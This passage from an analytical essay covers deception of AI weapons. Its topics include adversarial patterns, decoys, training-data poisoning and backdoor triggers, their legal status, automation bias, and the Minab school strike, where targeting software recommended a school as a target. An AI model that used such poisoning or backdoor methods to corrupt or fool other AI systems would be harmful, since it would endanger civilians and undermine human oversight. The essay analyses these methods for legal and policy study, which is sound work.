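| The weapon fires on its owner's forces | Yes |
| The weapon fires on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
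| The weapon wastes shots on anything else | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| The weapon makes more errors of any kind | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| The weapon misses the deceiver's forces | Usually not |

The false signal can fall into any of the first four rows. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, describes a hypothetical case in which an army hands out toy turtles at a market in an occupied town. A pattern on the shells makes the occupier's automatic guns identify the turtles as rifles, and the guns kill dozens of townspeople. The army that handed out the turtles has attacked civilians using its enemy's guns. The case has a basis in a 2017 experiment, in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90 per cent confidence, even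 when they turned it.

The decoy is harder to classify because its makers may want only to save their real launchers. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 statement of the law by an international group of experts, addresses a similar problem in hacking. Under the manual, a hacker who partly controls a weapon takes on an attacker's duties if they choose its targets or intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. Merely foreseeing indiscriminate strikes does not create those duties, though going ahead with the hack may still violate the duty to take care to spare civilians. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, similarly holds that someone who "parries" a weapon, turning its violence away from the intended target without choosing a new one, does not become the attacker.

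Kwik goes further and argues that foreseeing the harm is enough to make a deception an attack. A weapon's owner may be unable to notice a computed pattern before the weapon fires, so the deceiver may be the only one able to protect civilians. Under this test, placing a dummy launcher beside occupied houses would probably be an attack, while placing it in an empty field two kilometres away probably would not.

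Kwik's test also covers older forms of deception. During the Second World War, British false reports led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes that the British wanted to protect military targets, not to destroy English homes. If the British could foresee where the bombs would fall, his test would treat the false reports as an attack, while Boothby would probably call them a parry.

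Ukrainian crews who send false navigation signals to incoming drones could face a similar problem. Suppose a drone is heading for a crowded block of flats, and a false position would send it towards a few houses instead. Sending the signal would probably save lives, yet under Kwik's test the crew might count as attacking the people in those houses. The test is also hard to reconcile with the treaty, which defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary". Boothby's approach seems more sensible for a defender trying to reduce harm, while Kwik's is more persuasive when the deceiver moves the danger from soldiers to civilians.

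Even if the decoy is not an attack, its makers must take constant care to spare civilians, distinguish them from military targets, and protect those under their control as far as feasible. Kwik says they may not use a deception that will obviously cause a weapon to attack a crowded street. They do not, however, have to calculate whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

Timing affects what a deceiver can foresee. Someone who poisons training data a month before the model goes into service may not know where or how its owner will use it, so Kwik thinks the poisoning is less likely to count as an attack. A backdoor gives the deceiver more control over when and where the weapon fails, so using its trigger is more likely to count as an attack. That control is also evidence that the deceiver intended the result.

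### What the attacker still owes

A side that knows its enemy is deceiving its sensors must still protect civilians. Under the treaty, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations. If an enemy has disguised tanks as buses, the attacker must not treat every bus as a tank. It has to look for other evidence, perhaps from a second sensor or a person watching the video. If doubt remains about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are.

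Knowing about deception also changes how a commander weighs expected harm. In the earlier invented example, nets and dummies reduced the share of reports that were real trucks from 71 to 14 per cent. If destroying a truck is worth 100 points of military advantage, the expected value of striking a reported truck falls from 71 points to 14, while the danger to a family living nearby stays the same. The law does not prescribe this arithmetic, but a commander who knows about the dummies cannot reasonably plan as if every report were a truck.

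The owner of an AI weapon must keep checking that it works reliably and intervene if the enemy's interference endangers civilians. Kwik cites Boothby's view that the owner must do everything feasible to protect its weapons against known interference that would make them indiscriminate. Kwik limits the owner's responsibility to deceptions it could foresee and identify. An army might therefore escape blame the first time an undetectable pattern makes its weapon fail, but not if it discovers the cause and then sends out the same model unchanged.

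Attackers must also cancel or suspend a strike if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the expected harm would be excessive. They cannot do this once a drone has lost its control link, unless the drone can make the judgement itself. A commander who expects jamming must therefore reduce the risk before launch, for example by limiting the drone's search area and flight time, or by keeping it away from villages where the enemy has placed decoys.

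## Whether sensing or deception has the advantage, and how far to rely on autonomy

The transparency thesis holds that armies can no longer move without the enemy detecting and attacking them. An article in Small Wars Journal traces the thesis to the late Cold War and to writers who saw the 1991 Gulf War as an early example. The war in Ukraine revived the idea. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until 2024, said that each side could see everything the other was doing.

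The first premise is that sensors are almost everywhere. Jack Watling of RUSI, a British defence research institute, says in *How to fight in ‘hell’* (2025) that "pervasive networks and sensors" have made surprise difficult. But a deceiver needs the enemy to notice the false signals. *Deception In The 21st Century* notes that many American deceptions in the Pacific failed in the Second World War because Japan lacked the reconnaissance to detect them. An army in Ukraine seldom has that problem, but its enemy compares data from different sensors, so decoys there now need heat, radio transmissions and tracks, as Ryan and Singer found. Extra sensors therefore make the enemy more likely to notice a deception's false signals, but they also make the deception more expensive to maintain.

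The second premise is that AI can process everything the sensors collect. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute, object that detecting a force does not reveal its purpose. At Cannae in 216 BCE, the Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's army. They attacked its weak centre, as he had intended, and his stronger troops surrounded them.

Ukraine's attack into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 may be a modern case. The military blogger bjdunn61 argues in *Surprise is Achieved in the Commander's Mind* that the Russians saw the preparations but did not consider them a major threat. The blogger also assumes that local units reported the activity and headquarters dismissed their reports. If so, better recognition software might have counted the vehicles correctly without changing the outcome.

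According to the third premise, an army can strike whatever it detects. Watling says precision weapons expose concentrated forces to "rapid attrition", and Ukrainian drones now attack trucks far behind the front. Yet the Kursk attack succeeded at first. Within a week, Ukraine's top commander claimed that his forces controlled about 1,000 square kilometres. Ryan and Singer (Defense One, 2025) compare the attack to the D-Day deceptions and credit its success to misdirection on social media and about Ukraine's capabilities. The border was also lightly defended, and Russia had retaken nearly all the ground by the following spring.

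An army can do well at each step of finding and hitting a target and still miss many targets overall. Suppose it detects 95 per cent of trucks, its software recognizes 80 per cent of those, and a weapon reaches 70 per cent of the recognized trucks in time. The army then strikes 53 per cent of all trucks. A truck making one surprise move has a 47 per cent chance of getting through, but a truck making three trips has only about a 10 per cent chance of surviving them all, if the trips are independent. The transparency thesis is therefore more convincing for daily supply runs than for a single attack.

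### Shared failures and shared repairs

The opposing view is that automation makes deception easier, because a trick that fools one copy of a model can fool them all. Suppose a dummy convoy has a 50 per cent chance of fooling a drone operator. If 100 operators judge it independently, between 40 and 60 of them will almost always be fooled. If 100 drones carry the same model and see the convoy in the same way, either all of them will be fooled or none will. The average number fooled is 50 in both cases, but the deceiver has an even chance of fooling all the drones at once.

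Real drones fall between these extremes, since angle and light affect whether a trick works. A second model, like a second sensor, helps much less if it tends to fail when the first does. Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval officer, makes a similar point about planning software in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, arguing that agreement between systems trained on the same assumptions doesn't validate their conclusions because it only echoes those assumptions.

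A repair can also reach every copy, perhaps within hours of developers finishing it, but only if someone notices the trick and the drones can receive the update. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to presume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity. Drones stored near the front might then fly with the old model for weeks. A faulty repair would also reach every copy, so developers have to use some of the time they save to test each repair.

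### Costs and times that could settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is over how much it costs to create a false signature, how much it costs to tell it from a real one, and how long each side needs to adapt.

An army can make its dummy vehicles more effective by shooting down the drones that inspect them. Suppose a dummy made from a heated tent and a radio costs $300, and a reconnaissance flight to inspect it costs $100. With one dummy for every real vehicle, the drone's owner makes two flights per dummy and spends $200, less than the deceiver. Now suppose air defences shoot down one flight in ten and each lost drone costs $5,000. The average cost of a flight, including losses, rises to $600, so the owner spends $1,200 per dummy, four times what the deceiver spends.

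Adaptation can be measured similarly. If the deceiver introduces a new trick every *N* days and the owner takes *A* days to notice and fix it, the deception works for a fraction *A*/*N* of the time, up to 100 per cent.

| New trick introduced every | Time to notice and fix | Share of time that deception works |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21 days | 70% |
| 30 days | 6 days | 20% |
| 10 days | 21 days | 100% |
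| 10 days | 6 days | 60% |

In the table, every trick works fully until the model's owner counters it, and old tricks never work again. The first assumption favours the deceiver, because many new tricks will fail from the start. The second favours the owner, because a model retrained on new paint may become worse at recognizing an old disguise.

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published these figures for its drones or camouflage, so public evidence cannot show whether sensing or deception has the advantage in general. It does suggest that the advantage depends on the task. Sensing does better against vehicles that must use the same roads every day, while deception does better when it has to work only once or when the real equipment can stay under cover.

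### How far people defer to automated advice

One common safeguard is to have a person review what the software reports. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with students in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, they missed it about 40 per cent of the time, while students without an aid missed about 3 per cent of the same problems. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

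In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made mistakes from over-relying on automation as often as people working alone. Training about this danger reduced wrong actions but not missed problems. Missed problems matter for camouflage because the software fails to report a truck that is successfully hidden from it.

People do not always defer, however. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries and let them change their answers after receiving advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may differ among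 trained officers in combat.

Even an attentive reviewer adds little protection if the deception works on people too. Suppose software reports 60 of 100 dummies as real, and a person shown all 100 would accept 30. If their errors were independent, 18 dummies would pass both checks, but 30 would pass if every dummy that convinces the person also fools the software.

| Deception | What a reviewer of the same feed would see | Better check |
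|---|---|---|
| A computed pattern makes a tank read as a bus | A tank with an odd pattern | The reviewer may be enough |
| A net hides a truck from the software | Nothing, if the software selects the pictures | Random review of unflagged video |
| A heated, full-size dummy | A launcher | Another angle or sensor |
| A false entry in a target database | The same false entry | A recent image or an outside source |

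### The school in Minab

False entries can also arise without enemy deception. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

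O'Connor writes that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organizations, and that reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives a similar account. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so these explanations come mostly from unnamed officials.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that gives the fullest account. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base, and US databases still listed it as a military site. Walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected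 to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

Staff fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The New Arab cites a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform did display alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven.

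Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The program may have worked as designed, but that does not answer the officials' complaint, which is about what users believed it would do. Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies.

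In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blames the people who compiled the target list over decades. Albergotti's sources argue that AI could have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. By contrast, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both descriptions could be correct if people built the list and the software then ranked it. In that case, people made the original error, and the software helped turn it into a strike faster than people checked it.

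Working faster can let more errors through even if the share of bad records stays the same. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have outdated records. Reviewers who catch nine of them let one through, while hurried reviewers who catch half let five through. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the school before the launch.

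This kind of disaster can happen without AI. O'Connor compares Minab with the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's own data showed it climbing.

Nobody has suggested that Iran deceived the Americans at Minab. But an enemy who learned that a database was years out of date could exploit it without hacking anything, by moving a headquarters and letting missiles hit the empty building.

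### Three positions on reliance

One position is to limit autonomy to tasks in which errors are tolerable. An army can accept losing an unarmed supply drone to a false navigation signal, but not bombing a school. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London quoted by MyJoyOnline, warns that an emphasis on speed and scale leaves little time to verify targets. In case the limit on autonomy proves wrong, Brian Hudson proposes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that grave civilian harm should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account.

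Errors that are tolerable one at a time can be disastrous together. A Hornet wasted on a dummy costs about $6,000, but a brigade that wastes its whole stock in one night has none left to meet an attack. Because copies of a model can fail at the same time, planners need to judge a task by the worst harm an enemy could cause in one night, not by the average error.

Others would allow wider use as long as people can overrule the software. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. Srivatsan says that AI suggested about 42 targets an hour at Central Command, which would leave a single reviewer 86 seconds for each. Ten reviewers dividing the work would have had about 14 minutes per target. The hourly figure equals 1,000 targets spread evenly over 24 hours, so it may be an average and not a measured workload.

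Srivatsan's remedies are more useful than adding another approval step. Before an operation, commanders would write down what evidence would prove the plan wrong, and a designated officer would check that they had considered the case against it. Software for the most serious decisions would deliberately slow its users down. These measures suit a headquarters planning strikes days ahead, but they can't help with a drone that has lost its link and is seconds from its target.

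Supporters of a third position accept that AI, like any weapon, will sometimes fail, and concentrate on adapting faster. Daniels recommends testing systems in conditions not covered in training and speeding up feedback between troops and manufacturers, so that troops can use AI with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". Several technology companies supported the study, although Daniels alone is responsible for its conclusions.

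This comparison with ordinary weapons has limits, because an enemy can look for a model's weaknesses and use them at the worst moment, while studying a batch of faulty shells does not make them more faulty. To adapt quickly, an army also has to find out when it was wrong. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

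The American record on this is poor. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose when the US introduced Maven in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. Maven may not have caused the rise, because the US also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017 and analysts soon stopped using the first algorithms. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These fixes came only after the deaths, and they rely on more AI to catch mistakes missed by people who were already using it.

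### Doubt and false confidence in a crisis

Before a war, counter-AI can make a state doubt its own systems. Askew and Salinas recommend misleading an enemy's AI and also breaking the enemy's trust in it. In battle, that distrust could cause useful delay. In a crisis, a state that suspects its sensors are failing might put forces on alert, disperse its aircraft or send crewed planes to look. Its opponent could mistake any of these for preparations to attack.

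Doubting a warning can also prevent a war. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. He drew on knowledge that a reviewer limited to the satellite data would have lacked.

The opposite danger is trusting AI too much. Torpey describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot falsely indicated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, which nearly led American forces to board it. No enemy is known to have caused the mistake. Srivatsan gives a hypothetical case in which planning software trained on decades without nuclear use rates a Pakistani nuclear strike as too unlikely for commanders to consider.

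A state may also wrongly believe that it has blinded its opponent. Suppose it expects to gain 1 point from a successful surprise attack and lose 4 from a failed one. Attacking appears worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80 per cent. From tests on a captured drone, the state estimates the chance at 90 per cent, for an expected gain of half a point. If the opponent has since replaced the drone's model and the real chance is 50 per cent, the expected result is a loss of 1.5 points. The attacker might not discover the change until the attack has begun. The opponent could encourage the mistake by ignoring disguised vehicles that it had recognized.

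Secret tricks do little to deter an opponent. If a state threatens to exploit a weakness in the opponent's software, the opponent will look for it. If the state keeps the weakness secret, the opponent does not know there is anything to fear, and the next software update may remove it. That risk tempts the state to attack while the trick still works. States do not always give in to this temptation, and in the Second World War there was a long delay before either side used radar foil.
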